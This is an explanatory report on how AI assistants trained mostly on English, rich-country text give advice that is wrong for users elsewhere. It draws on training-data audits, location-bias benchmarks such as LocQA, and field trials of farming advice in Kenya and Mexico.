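# Locally wrong advice from AI models trained on rich-country knowledge

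## What makes advice wrong for a place

People in almost every country ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about farming, health, law and money. These assistants run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text. As far as outsiders can tell, most of the training text is in English and comes from rich countries, above all the United States. An assistant can therefore give advice that would be good in Ohio but wrong where the user lives, because the advice depends on laws, medicines, seasons, prices or services that do not exist there.

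Suppose a smallholder in western Kenya (a farmer who works a small plot, usually under two hectares, mostly with family labour) asks when to plant maize and how much fertiliser to buy. Hardly any part of a good answer can be taken from advice for another country.

Farmers in the American Midwest wait for the soil to warm in spring before they plant. Farmers in western Kenya, on the equator, wait for the long rains, the main rainy season, which normally runs from March to May. In 2026 even the official forecast got the start wrong. In early February the Kenya Meteorological Department's *Technical Statement from the Twelfth National Climate Outlook Forum* predicted a "normal to late onset", but the rains began in mid-February over the western, central and highland regions, according to Nairobi Leo's *Kenya Met issues new update ahead of March May long rains*. The department issued its *March-April-May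 2026 Rainfall Season Onset Update* on 24 February, after the rains had begun. The department counts the season as begun after at least 20 mm of rain in three consecutive days, with no dry spell of more than seven days afterwards, but farmers have to decide whether to plant before they know if a dry spell will follow.

The US Geological Survey's *East Africa Seasonal Monitor* (2026) reported in April that many farmers across the region had missed the early start of the rains because the previous season's crop still stood in their fields, and that others had held off for fear of a false start. A dry spell followed, and by July Kenyan farmers were preparing to clear withered maize and plant again in September, well outside the usual calendar, as Rutto and Obare reported in *Desperate maize farmers seek subsidies to plant in September after failed crop*. The textbook advice for the long rains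 is to plant in March. In February 2026 that advice would have led farmers to plant late, and in July it would have been no use to those whose crop had failed.

The right amount of fertiliser depends on which nutrients the soil lacks and how acid it is. The right product depends on which fertilisers and seed varieties Kenyan regulators have approved and which of them the nearest dealer stocks. Prices and subsidies can also change within a season. In August 2026 the Kenyan government cut the price of a 50-kilogram bag of subsidised fertiliser from 2,500 to 2,000 shillings and of certified maize seed from 300 to 150 shillings a kilogram, according to Capital FM's *Govt Cuts Fertilizer and Maize Seed Prices in New Farmer Subsidy* (2026). A farmer who had budgeted for the September replanting at July's prices would have set aside a quarter more than needed for fertiliser and twice as much as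 needed for seed. Good advice also depends on whether anyone will lend the farmer money months before the harvest, and on what terms. Whether the extra maize repays the outlay is a separate question that has its own field research.

### Three failures

A *wrong default* is an answer given for a place the model assumed and the user did not mean. For example, Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, cite a report of accountants correcting AI-generated guidance that had applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. Wrong defaults arise when a question is underspecified, meaning that its right answer depends on a fact the user has not given, in this case the location. The language of the question rarely reveals the location. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, point out that French is an official language of 29 countries, from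 Switzerland to Haiti. Wang and Suresh add that immigrants and foreign students often write in the language they find most comfortable, which may be unrelated to the country whose rules apply to them.

A *local knowledge gap* is an answer given for the right place with false, outdated or missing facts about it. Wang and Suresh also cite a guide to UK employment disputes which warns that chatbots import law from other countries, which is a wrong default, and miss tribunal deadlines. A wrong deadline is a local knowledge gap if the user has said that the dispute is in Britain and the chatbot has answered for a British tribunal. It may be impossible to tell from the ruined claim alone which error the chatbot made.

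*Infeasible advice* is factually right, but the user cannot carry it out with the money, inputs or services available. For example, a clinic nurse might describe a patient's sudden, severe headache to an AI model, which replies that the patient needs a brain scan that day. A neurologist would agree, but if the nearest scanner is a day's travel away and a scan costs more than the family earns in a month, the nurse still does not know what to do next.

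Each failure needs its own test. To catch a wrong default, a tester has to leave the country out of the question and see which country the answer fits. Mor-Lan and colleagues argue that naming the country hides the problem, because a model may contain the right fact about Indonesia and still give the American one to a person who asks in Indonesian. To find a local knowledge gap, the tester names the country and compares the reply with a golden answer, a reference answer that experts have written or approved.

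Even then, the language of the test matters. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a test of knowledge about Nigeria, used the same questions in English and in Nigerian languages. When the questions were in Yorùbá instead of English, models' accuracy fell by 22 to 24 percentage points on facts about Britain and the United States, but by only 9 points on facts about Nigeria, where accuracy in English was already low and had less room to fall. Judging the models only by the size of the drop would give the false impression that they handled questions about Nigeria best.

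Infeasible advice can't be identified with an answer key, because every fact in it may be correct. Identifying it requires a clinician or agronomist who works in the district, or a researcher who goes back to find out what the user managed to do.

The remedies differ in the same way. Against wrong defaults, Wang and Suresh recommend that the assistant ask where the user is, or at least say at the top which country the answer is for. Neither helps a model that has no current price for a bag of fertiliser in Kenya. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches relevant documents and the model answers from them. How local the answers are depends on the documents, and *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models with web search drew on less local news than ordinary search engines did. Even complete documentation of Kenyan agriculture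 would not include how much cash a particular farmer has.

Fixing one failure can also expose another. An assistant that starts asking for locations will give fewer American answers and more Kenyan ones, but its knowledge of Kenya may well be its weakest. An evaluation that counted only wrong defaults would then show a large improvement, even though the farmer might never notice one.

All three failures are distinct from prejudice about places. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) found such prejudice in the low ratings for intelligence and morality that models gave to poorer regions. Another example is the world map of "smarter" countries in the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*.

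### How a model is made, and from what

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage can tilt it towards some places. In *pretraining*, the model learns to continue text by repeatedly predicting the next piece across a very large collection. Much of that collection comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies billions of web pages. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that pretraining takes so long that every model has a knowledge cutoff. If the cutoff is in spring 2026, the training data cannot include a subsidy announced that August. Learning to predict text might also give a model the wrong defaults. If the English words "income tax" mostly appear near American agencies and forms, then those are the likeliest continuation. Wang and Suresh offer this as a plausible mechanism but add that their audit cannot separate it from others.

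*Instruction tuning* is further training that teaches a model that only continues text to follow requests. It may be a separate cause of locally wrong advice, since Mor-Lan and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models favoured American answers more strongly than the untuned versions of the same models did.

The last factor is the *system prompt*, the instructions that the operator of a service gives the model before the user writes anything. When Wang and Suresh told models to give only one answer, the share of replies that committed to a single country rose from 37 to 76 per cent among models from US developers, and from 44 to 72 per cent among models from Chinese developers. The instruction contained no information about where the user was. An operator who asks for short, confident replies may therefore get more replies that assume the wrong country.

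Exact figures on the makeup of current models' training text are mostly not public. In *What Carries Forward?*, Ul Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria, and only two releases met the criterion on the languages of the pretraining data. These were all models that anyone can download; makers of proprietary models usually keep the detailed composition private. Disclosure is not steadily improving either. Meta's Llama 2 met the language criterion, but its successor Llama 3.1 did not.

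The available figures are for older models, whose training data was heavily skewed towards English. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, put the English share at about 93 per cent for GPT-3, 90 per cent for Llama 2 and nearly 90 per cent for Claude 2. Wang and Suresh report that about 8 per cent of Llama 3's training data was non-English text, and the rest was English, computer code and mathematics. Later models may well have been trained on a broader mix.

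The web itself is less English than that. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) report in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* that English accounts for 42.1 per cent of Common Crawl's pages, against 18.5 per cent of the world's speakers. Comparing pages with training text is rough, but it suggests that the early models were so English partly because of what developers chose to keep. Common Crawl also concedes that its data "has always been biased towards English content".

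Text in English doesn't always come from rich countries, though. Kenya's weather service publishes in English, and so do the courts of Nigeria and India. For the farmer, it matters where a text comes from and what it is about, which is harder to count than its language. Common Crawl sorts its pages by the ending of the web address. In 2026 European endings accounted for 29.7 per cent of pages, Asian ones for 8.9, South American ones for 3.0 and African ones for 0.6, though Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people. Another 45 per cent of pages ended in .com or .net, which could come from anywhere. Among pages whose endings indicate a continent, Africa's share is still only about 1.3 per cent.

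In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used clues in web addresses to assign regions to documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training collections with 30.9 billion documents between them. They could assign a region to only a quarter of the documents, and among those, the number per region varied by a factor of more than a hundred. The largest group was British English, with 1.33 billion documents, probably because many American sites use .com, which doesn't identify a region. Chichewa text from Malawi came to 546 documents. Small groups can also depend heavily on one website. In a third of the language-and-region groups that the team examined closely, more than half the documents came from one site, and some groups came entirely from a single site, typically a multilingual portal or a machine-translated content farm.

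The same work also shows why counting languages alone can mislead. In an early version that used only a sample of the English documents, the Caribbean appeared blank. Including all the English text filled the gap.

Other counts show a similar imbalance. African languages make up less than 0.5 per cent of a large web collection examined in the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026). *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, speech and video datasets in which South American material averaged under 0.2 per cent. Nayeem and Rafiei counted spelling pairs such as "color" and "colour" and found that American forms were more common in all six pretraining collections and all 21 tuning datasets they checked, making up 76 per cent of the occurrences in the tuning data. Kenya, Nigeria and India inherited British conventions, so the count suggests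 whose English is most common in the training data. It is weak evidence about subject matter, because many people outside the United States write American English.

### Why "how often?" has no single answer

It would be convenient to have one percentage for how often AI advice is wrong for the user's place. For any one model, that percentage would be a weighted sum:

$$R = \sum_q w_q \,\big[\, s_q K_q + (1 - s_q)\, U_q \,\big]$$

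Here $R$ is the share of all answers that are wrong for the place where the user lives. Each $q$ is a kind of question, such as Kenyan farmers' questions about planting dates or Canadians' questions about tax deductions.

The weight $w_q$ is the share of all questions that belong to kind $q$, and the weights add up to one. AI companies hold the logs that would give the real weights, so researchers mostly have to invent their own. *Location Not Found* uses 44 questions asked in 12 languages. Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts, and they warn that these prompts are not a representative sample of what people ask. A percentage from either study is a rate for that study's list of questions, and it would change if the list had more questions about tax and fewer about arithmetic.

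The term $s_q$ is the share of users whose location the model is given, either by the user or by the service. It is one in a test that always names the country and zero in an audit that never does. Real services fall in between, and an operator can raise the share, for example by including the word "Kenya" in the system prompt of an assistant built for Kenyan farmers.

$K_q$ is the error rate when the model knows the user's location, and $U_q$ is the error rate when it does not. Knowledge gaps and infeasible advice contribute to both rates, while wrong defaults contribute almost entirely to $U_q$. A model that assumes the wrong country can still be correct if the two countries share an answer, as the United States and Indonesia do on the drinking age. A model that asks where the user is before answering also avoids giving wrong advice.

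Both error rates also depend on what the researcher counts as wrong. They fall if the researcher leaves out infeasible advice. The researcher also has to decide whether a reply is wrong if it gives the correct Indonesian emergency number and then adds the American one for no reason, which reasonable people could disagree about.

Many studies use *LLM-as-a-judge*, in which one language model grades another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Mor-Lan and colleagues used this method, and the model's judgments matched human ones in 92 per cent of the 80 cases they checked. Wang and Suresh instead had one bilingual annotator label all 2,520 replies by hand, because they thought a model judge might share the assumptions being tested. A second person relabelled 150 of the replies and agreed on 83 per cent. The tasks were different, so these figures don't prove that machines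 grade better than people, but they do show that human labels aren't fully reliable either.

Finally, the whole sum applies to only one model, and models differ a lot. *NaijaFacts* found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all of their knowledge about Britain and the United States when asked in a Nigerian language, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third. A rate for AI as a whole would also have to weight each model by how many people use it, and those weights change with every release.

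## Field evidence from farming advice before chatbots

Long before chatbots, economists were measuring what happens when farmers use advice developed elsewhere. Unlike most people who test AI models, they could measure the resulting harvest. Much of the advice they studied came through *agricultural extension*, the public or private services that bring farming advice to farmers. Some of it came from overseas, but a good deal came from research stations in the same country, and even that distance was sometimes enough to make it wrong.

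### Research aimed at rich countries' pests

An adviser can recommend only the seeds and chemicals that somebody has developed. In *Inappropriate Technology*, Moscona and Sastry (2025) asked whether agricultural research suits the rich countries that do most of it and suits other places badly. Pests make a good test because different countries have different insects and fungi, and a seed that resists one pest may not help against another. Moscona and Sastry used text analysis to match the world's agricultural patents to specific pests and plant diseases, then combined these matches with data on where each pest lives and which crops it attacks.

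Slides by Moscona (2023) give an average of 57.2 patents for each pest present in the United States and 11.1 for each pest absent from it. Pests found only in the United States averaged 42.1 patents, compared with 1.9 for those found only in India and 1.0 for those found only in Brazil, although India and Brazil are two of the largest farming countries in the world.

This can happen without any prejudice against Indian farmers, because inventors everywhere focus on the pests around them. A country's own inventors had 1.7 patents per pest found there and 0.1 per pest not found there. If most inventors live in a few countries, those countries' pests get most of the attention.

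Patent counts alone don't show that anyone is worse off, since a pest with few patents may also do little damage. Moscona and Sastry therefore also looked at seeds and harvests. They found that countries whose pests differed more from those of the leading research countries received fewer new plant varieties and produced less. Using these estimates in an economic model, they concluded that technology made for other places explains 15 to 20 per cent of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries. Unlike the patent counts, that figure depends on the model.

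### The dose that pays

A fertiliser dose can also be right in one place and wrong in another when the soil and the crop are exactly the same, because prices differ. Agronomists often describe how grain yield responds to nitrogen with a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens:

$$Y = a + bN - cN^2$$

Here $Y$ is the yield and $N$ the nitrogen applied, both in kilograms per hectare. The yield without nitrogen is $a$, the first kilogram of nitrogen adds about $b$ kilograms of grain, and $c$ sets how fast the benefit of each further kilogram shrinks.

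Let $r$ be the price of a kilogram of nitrogen divided by the price of a kilogram of grain. A farmer who buys one more kilogram of nitrogen pays the equivalent of $r$ kilograms of grain and harvests about $b - 2cN$ kilograms more. It pays to keep adding nitrogen until the two are equal, which gives the most profitable dose:

$$N^* = \frac{b - r}{2c}$$

With illustrative values of $b = 24$ and $c = 0.08$, the best dose is 112.5 kg per hectare if nitrogen costs six times as much as grain, and 62.5 kg if it costs fourteen times as much.

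Now suppose that a farmer who faces the higher price follows the advice meant for the lower one. The 112.5 kg of nitrogen still produce 1,687.5 kg of extra grain. The *value-cost ratio* is the value of the extra harvest divided by the cost of the input, which here equals $(b - cN)/r$. At the lower price the ratio is 2.5, so each shilling spent on nitrogen returns grain worth 2.5 shillings. At the higher price it is about 1.07.

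The farmer still gains the equivalent of 112.5 kg of grain, but the smaller dose would have left a gain of 312.5 kg for a little over half the outlay. Either a loan at 8 per cent for the season or a grain response 10 per cent weaker than expected would turn the 112.5 kg gain into a loss.

Prices from western Kenya show how much $r$ can vary within one district. *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2008) describes trials there, at a time when a kilogram of fertiliser cost about 30 shillings and a tin holding about two kilograms of maize cost 25 to 40 shillings. The fertiliser used for top dressing, calcium ammonium nitrate, is a little over a quarter nitrogen, so $r$ was roughly 6 to 9. But those maize prices come from the weeks just before the next harvest, when maize is scarcest. A farmer who needed cash and sold at half the price straight after the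 harvest would have faced an $r$ of roughly 12 to 18.

Duflo and her colleagues wanted to know whether following Kenya's official advice made money on ordinary farms. For maize, the Ministry of Agriculture recommended a full package of hybrid seed, one fertiliser at planting and another as top dressing when the plants were knee-high. It based this on results from research farms, where hybrid seed and fertiliser had raised yields by 40 to 100 per cent.

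Over six seasons from July 2000, the researchers picked farmers at random from lists of school parents in Busia, a fairly poor district. On each farm, staff of a Dutch charity measured out three small adjacent plots and assigned the treatments at random. One plot always had traditional seed and no fertiliser. In the first two seasons, another plot got the full package. Several trials compared amounts of top dressing, from a quarter of a teaspoon to a full teaspoon for each planting hole. The charity paid for the inputs, and its staff applied them with the farmers and weighed the maize.

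| Treatment | Average rise in yield | Average return over the season | Median return | Average value-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ teaspoon of top dressing | 28.1% | 4.8% | −27.7% | 1.05 |
| ½ teaspoon | 47.6% | 36.0% | 23.9% | 1.36 |
| 1 teaspoon | 63.1% | −10.8% | −16.9% | 0.89 |
| Full official package | 90.6% | −38.9% | −49.4% | 0.61 |

The ministry's package nearly doubled the harvest, as it had on the research farms, but the average farmer would have lost 39 per cent of the money spent on it. An expert who checked only the ministry's claim about yields would have found it correct and approved the advice. Half a teaspoon of top dressing with traditional seed produced much less maize than the package but made a profit. On a typical holding of just under an acre, it would have raised net farm income by about 15 per cent, which is more than a month's agricultural wages.

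The result for a quarter of a teaspoon is too noisy to mean much, and the loss on a full teaspoon could be chance. The loss on the official package is well outside the margin of error, although it rests on only 85 farms. The true loss is probably larger, because trained staff helped apply the inputs and the researchers valued the maize at its highest price of the season. The package may still be profitable for farmers who can add other inputs that those in Busia lacked.

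Farmers elsewhere have spotted the same problem without a trial. *Improving agricultural information and extension services to increase small-scale farmer productivity*, a review by J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments on poverty, describes seaweed farmers in Bali who kept their traditional spacing. The local extension programme recommended a different spacing that would have raised their yields but cut their profits.

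### Why the same seed pays one farmer and not another

An average return can hide large differences between farmers. Kenyan farmers had known about hybrid maize since the 1960s, and research stations kept reporting large gains from it, yet many farmers did not plant it. In *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (2009, published in *Econometrica* in 2011), Suri asked whether these farmers were making a mistake.

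Ignorance was an unlikely explanation. About 90 per cent of the households in the data had planted hybrid maize at some point, and on average they had first done so 19 years earlier. At least 30 per cent of households started or stopped planting it between one survey and the next.

Farmers who choose hybrid seed may be those who gain most from it, or may be better farmers anyway, so comparing the harvests of users and non-users would not settle the question. Suri had surveys of the same households between 1996 and 2004, which showed what many of them harvested both with and without hybrid seed. The model separates how productive a farmer is with any seed from how much *more* productive that farmer is with hybrid, and allows that gain to influence the decision to plant it.

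The average gain in yield from hybrid maize was about 60 per cent, but it ranged from zero or below to about 150 per cent. Suri found three groups of farmers. A small group would have gained the most but never planted hybrid maize, mostly because they lived far from anyone who sold seed and fertiliser. A larger group had lower but still substantial gains and planted it every season. The third group gained almost nothing after costs and kept switching between planting it and not.

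"Plant hybrid maize" would have been good advice on average, but of little use to the first and third groups. The first group needed a seed dealer within reach, so the advice was infeasible in the sense of the previous section. The third group would have needed a better hybrid.

The estimate for the first group is open to some doubt because it describes harvests that these farmers never had, so it depends heavily on the model. Simpler methods applied to the same surveys gave average gains from about zero to 200 per cent. Duflo and colleagues found little difference in the return to fertiliser between farms in Busia, but their measurements were noisy and covered only one district, while Suri's surveys covered twenty-two.

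The two papers also disagree about why farmers ignore advice. Suri takes a refusal as a sign that the advice would not have been profitable after all costs. Duflo and colleagues think that some farmers do miss out on profit. In a related experiment, they offered fertiliser at full price but with free delivery right after the harvest, when farmers have cash, and the share using it rose by at least a third. The same offer later in the season, when the crop needed the fertiliser, had no effect. A farmer's refusal is therefore some evidence against a recommendation, but it may also mean that the advice came at the wrong time of year.

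The range of seed was narrow as well. About 70 per cent of the plots in Suri's data grew a hybrid from 1986. Suri also cites a set of experiments which found that stem borers, a group of insects, destroyed 13.5 per cent of Kenya's maize crop. Bird and colleagues, in *Filling a niche*, argue that a shortage of varieties suited to local conditions helps explain why African farmers have not taken up more improved seed. This is the problem Moscona and Sastry describe, seen from the farmer's side. Kenya may be less stagnant than this suggests, though. *Maize Hybrid Change on Household Farms in Kenya* draws on repeated household surveys that show both yields and the use of hybrids rising.

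### Training and Visit

If returns differ this much between farmers, it seems odd to give them all the same advice. Yet the World Bank backed a system that came close to doing so, *Training and Visit*, in over 50 developing countries between 1975 and 1998, according to Anderson, Feder and Ganguly (2006) in *The rise and fall of training and visit extension*.

The founding text, Benor and Harrison's *Agricultural extension*, sets out a strict routine. Village extension workers spent one day a week in training and much of the rest visiting farmers, under several layers of supervisors. In Kenya and elsewhere they concentrated on selected "contact farmers", who were supposed to pass on to their neighbours what they learned. Researchers supplied the advice as short messages tied to the stage of the season, such as how far apart to plant.

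The routine was meant to help governments that already employed large numbers of field workers but got little from them. According to a paper from ODI, a British development think tank, the reasoning was that regular training, a narrow range of tasks and more frequent contact with farmers would make the same people far more productive.

Such a service has good reasons to use uniform messages. One message is cheap to prepare, and an agent with little schooling can learn it in a day. A supervisor who knows what every agent was supposed to teach this fortnight can also check by asking farmers whether they heard it, which is nearly impossible if each farmer gets different advice. Agents are also always scarce. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) puts the ratio at fewer than one agent for every 750 farmers in India and one for every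 1,000 in Kenya. At five proper visits a day, an agent with 1,000 farmers would need 200 working days to see each of them once.

Kenya adopted the system in 1982 and soon extended it to about 90 per cent of its arable land. The World Bank's *Agricultural Extension* (1999), a summary of its own evaluation, reports that evaluators returned to households interviewed in 1982 and 1990 and could not establish that extension had made farms more productive.

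Most farmers had little contact with agents. Agents were supposed to visit 20 to 30 per cent of farmers in their fields each month, but only 2 per cent of all farmers, and 7 per cent of contact farmers, saw an agent in the fields that often. In 1996 a lack of funds disrupted fieldwork for almost the whole year, but 60 per cent of the contact farmers noticed no change.

The evaluators also criticised the content of the advice. Farmers wanted help with complicated practices and got simple messages, mostly about maize. Poorer farmers wanted cheaper techniques, advice on selling their produce and information about crops that their richer neighbours did not grow. The agents kept visiting the more productive areas even after they had run out of new things to recommend there. Personal visits are best suited to advice about a particular farm, but the service used them for messages that a radio programme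 could have delivered. One lesson the evaluators drew was that delivering standard messages by a uniform method limits what extension can achieve.

Too few farmers in Kenya received uniform advice to conclude that it failed there. The evaluators' findings on relevance are hard to reconcile. Most farmers, even most contact farmers, had not applied the agents' recommendations, but over 80 per cent of those who knew of a given practice had adopted it, however complicated it was. The evaluators concluded that lack of information was the main obstacle, which supports reaching more people, possibly with simple messages.

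Delivery went better elsewhere, and *The Training and Visit Extension System* found that agents regularly visited 85 per cent of contact farmers. Anderson and colleagues attribute the system's disappearance mainly to running costs that governments could not cover from their own budgets. But a brief from CGIAR, a network of international agricultural research centres, warns that efforts to improve extension still often use "best practice" blueprints that suit local conditions poorly.

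### Does more local detail help?

The obvious alternative to uniform advice is to test each farmer's soil and recommend exactly what it lacks. Corral, Giné and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomy and Specificity in Agricultural Technology Adoption*, tried this with 678 maize farmers in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala. They took soil samples from every farmer's plot and assigned the farmers at random to five groups:

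- Recommendations for the farmer's own plot, plus a grant of 2,000 pesos (about $150) for the recommended inputs only.
- Recommendations based on the average soil of the farmer's locality, plus the same restricted grant.
- The locality's recommendations, plus a grant for any inputs that the dealer sold.
- The locality's recommendations without a grant.
- No help until the following year, when these farmers got soil results and recommendations.

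The first four groups also got visits from extension workers.

Tlaxcala looks well suited to plot-by-plot advice, because only 11 per cent of the variation in soil nitrogen lay between localities. The rest was between plots in the same locality. Corral and colleagues give the example of two farmers, one whose plot lacks 20 kg of a nutrient and one whose plot has 20 kg too much. Their average shortfall is zero, so the locality's recommendation is to add none, which is correct for the second farmer but leaves the first 20 kg short.

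Farmers given plot-specific advice did not adopt detectably more of the new practices than those given advice based on the local average, and their yields and profits were not detectably higher. According to J-PAL's *Encouraging Technology Adoption in Agriculture through Recommendations and In-Kind Transfers*, farmers who also received a grant adopted about twice as many of the recommended practices as those who received only advice, and harvested 12 to 17 per cent more maize than the comparison group in a drought year. Their profits did not rise measurably. Two years later, the farmers who could spend the grant as they liked were the most likely to have kept up the new practices.

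This is weaker evidence against the value of local detail than it looks. The trial split 678 farmers between five groups, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Plot-specific recommendations also cost more to follow because, as in the two-farmer example, one plot's surplus can't fill another's shortage. The main measure counted how many new practices a farmer had adopted, which is a poor guide to whether the dose was right.

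Soil testing showed that, before the trial, the farmers were using 77 per cent more urea than their soil called for and only 28 per cent of the recommended potassium chloride. A generic fertiliser campaign would have made this imbalance worse, since many of the farmers needed advice to buy less of one fertiliser. A revised version of the paper, *Appropriate Technology Use and Autonomy*, reports that the programme reduced total fertiliser use without lowering yields.

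Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of cheap, simple advice, described in *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change*. Their six experiments in Kenya and Rwanda between 2015 and 2019 covered 128,000 farmers, with between 773 and 82,873 in each. A Kenyan public research agency ran one of the text-message programmes, two nonprofits jointly ran two, and One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that sells farm inputs on credit, ran three. All six programmes recommended agricultural lime, a cheap powder that makes soil less acidic, and four also recommended particular fertilisers.

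The researchers used One Acre Fund's sales records and discount coupons redeemed at local shops to measure what farmers bought. This was more reliable than asking the farmers. In two of the programmes, the effect on lime looked larger in farmers' own reports, and some of them named shops that had not stocked any lime that season.

Across all six experiments, the messages multiplied the odds of following a recommendation by 1.22 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 1.29). If 10 per cent of farmers would have bought lime without the texts, about 12 per cent would buy it with them. The effect is small, but a text costs a cent or less. Fabregas and colleagues estimate that getting one more farmer to try lime cost about $1.50 in messages, compared with $38 to $46 for field days, where farmers gather to look at test plots.

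They estimate benefits of up to 46 times the cost for a very large programme that promotes both lime and fertiliser. The estimate is rough because they did not measure harvests and took the yield gains from other trials.

Two of the experiments directly tested the effect of local detail. Some farmers got a general message about acid soil and lime. Others also learned how acid the soil in their area was and how much lime to use. Farmers who got the detailed messages learned more about lime in one of the experiments, but were no more likely to buy it in either. Phone calls from a field officer who could answer questions did not increase purchases either. When farmers could request such a call, only 13 per cent did.

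These experiments varied how much local information farmers read, not whether the advice was right. In the One Acre Fund experiment, every message recommended lime. Somebody had already used soil data to work out that lime suited the area, so even the short message, which didn't mention this work, gave advice based on local data.

Area-level advice was also unusually safe in this case. Fabregas and colleagues looked at over 9,000 soil tests from the region and estimated, after allowing for laboratory error, that more than 96 per cent of soils in areas where the programmes recommended lime had a pH below the ideal range for crops. The few farmers who didn't need lime lost little, because the messages raised spending on it by less than a dollar per farmer and the recommended amounts were too small to harm the soil. An individual soil test cost $15 to $20, so even a perfect one would have cost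 many times more than the mistake it prevented. Later tools such as RiceAdvice ask the farmer questions about the field instead, which is cheaper than a laboratory test. For the ministry's maize package in Busia, where the average farmer stood to lose 39 per cent of the outlay, a trial on a corner of the field would have been well worthwhile.

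## Audits that leave the country out of the question

An extension agent in Busia may have recommended the wrong dose, but the agent knew that the farm was in Kenya. A chatbot often has only the question and its language to indicate where the user is. Two audits from 2026 removed every other clue and recorded which country the answers fitted. They measure only $U_q$, the error rate introduced earlier for users whose location the model isn't given.

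### American answers in eleven languages

The larger audit is LocQA, a test that Mor-Lan and colleagues built mostly at Google Research for *Location Not Found*. Its 44 questions include "What is the national emergency phone number?" and "When does the fiscal year start?". Sixteen bilingual annotators translated them into 12 languages and looked up the answers for 49 language-country pairs. French, for example, has separate answers for France, Belgium, Switzerland, Canada, Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The annotators deliberately kept the wording vague, so the Hebrew question about parliament uses the general word because "Knesset" would have identified the country as Israel.

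The team put the questions to 32 models without any instructions. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then picked out the answers that each reply offered as valid. For each language other than English, the US-bias score is

$$B_{US} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q} \,(o_q - e_q)$$

Here $|Q|$ is the number of questions. The observed term $o_q$ is 1 if the reply to question $q$ includes the American answer and 0 if it does not. The expected term $e_q$ is the share of that language's countries where the American answer is also correct.

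Suppose four countries share a language and two of them use 911 as their emergency number, as the United States does. Then $e_q$ is 0.5, and a reply scores +0.5 if it includes 911 and −0.5 if it doesn't. A model that picked one of the four countries at random and gave only that country's number would average zero.

The overall score is the average over the eleven languages, so Spanish, with its 20 countries, has the same weight as Hindi, with one. American answers appeared in 50 per cent of replies, against an expected 26 per cent, which gives an average score of 0.24. Scores for models ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

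A score of 0.24 does not mean that 24 per cent of the answers were wrong. In the example above, the best possible reply would give both emergency numbers and say which countries use each, and it would still score +0.5. The breakdown of the American answers is more informative:

| What the reply did | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added the American answer to a correct local one | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, a model listed the codes for Korea, the US and Japan |
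| Chose the valid answer that matches the American one | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model gave 911, which is right for Mexico but not for Spain |
| Replaced the local answer with the American one | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gave the date in 1787 |
| Explained the local answer by contrast with the US | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, a model compared Spanish with English |

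In most of the remaining cases, the American answer was simply correct.

Only the replaced answers, about one reply in fifteen, are clearly wrong defaults. Answers like the 911 one are wrong for some users and right for others. Even if all of those were wrong, the two kinds together would make up only about one reply in seven.

The most common kind doesn't obviously harm anyone. The Korean reply began by saying that the code depends on the user's location, and it labelled each code with its country. A user in Korea and a Korean speaker in Los Angeles would both find the right code. An unneeded American fact could do more damage in a list of medicine doses, or if the reply didn't label it. LocQA has no evidence either way, because it involved no users.

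The judge model adds some uncertainty. Repeating the evaluation with GPT-5-mini as the judge gave almost the same US-bias scores (a correlation of 0.99), so the ranking of models hardly depends on the choice of judge. But two judges can make the same mistakes, and the human check covered only 80 judgments. If about 8 per cent of judgments are wrong, the true share of a category measured at 6.5 per cent of replies could be quite different.

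In another 18.2 per cent of replies, the judge found neither a local answer nor the American one. Some were refusals, and others hedged without giving a concrete answer. Such replies lower the score, and models that gave concrete answers more often tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.80). A model can therefore score low because it seldom gives a concrete answer, which may be sensible when the question doesn't name a country. The ranking of models stayed similar when the team left these replies out.

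The scores also varied by topic. American answers appeared in 41 per cent of replies on government and infrastructure, against an expected 10 per cent, and in 59 per cent of replies on law, against an expected 54. The small gap on law is weak evidence that legal advice is sound, because the category has only three questions, on jaywalking fines, paid holidays and pepper spray. Two are yes-or-no questions, on which many countries will agree with the United States by chance. Nine of the questions in LocQA are about language, such as the longest word in the dictionary, and none is about crops or medicines.

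### Honduras and Mexico

American answers are not the only possible wrong default. A Honduran who asks in Spanish may get the answer for Mexico. To measure this, Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated a regional-bias ratio for each country within a language:

$$B_R(c) = \frac{\text{country } c\text{'s share of the matches in the model's replies}}{\text{country } c\text{'s share of the matches in the answer key}}$$

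An answer that several countries share counts as a match for each of them. If Haiti had 10 per cent of the matches in the French answer key and 8 per cent of those in a model's replies, its ratio would be 0.8. A ratio above 1 means that a country has a larger share of the matches in the model's replies than in the key.

In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina were above 1, and Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador were below 1. In French, France was above 1, and Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo were below. In English, the United States was above 1, and South Africa, Australia and New Zealand were below.

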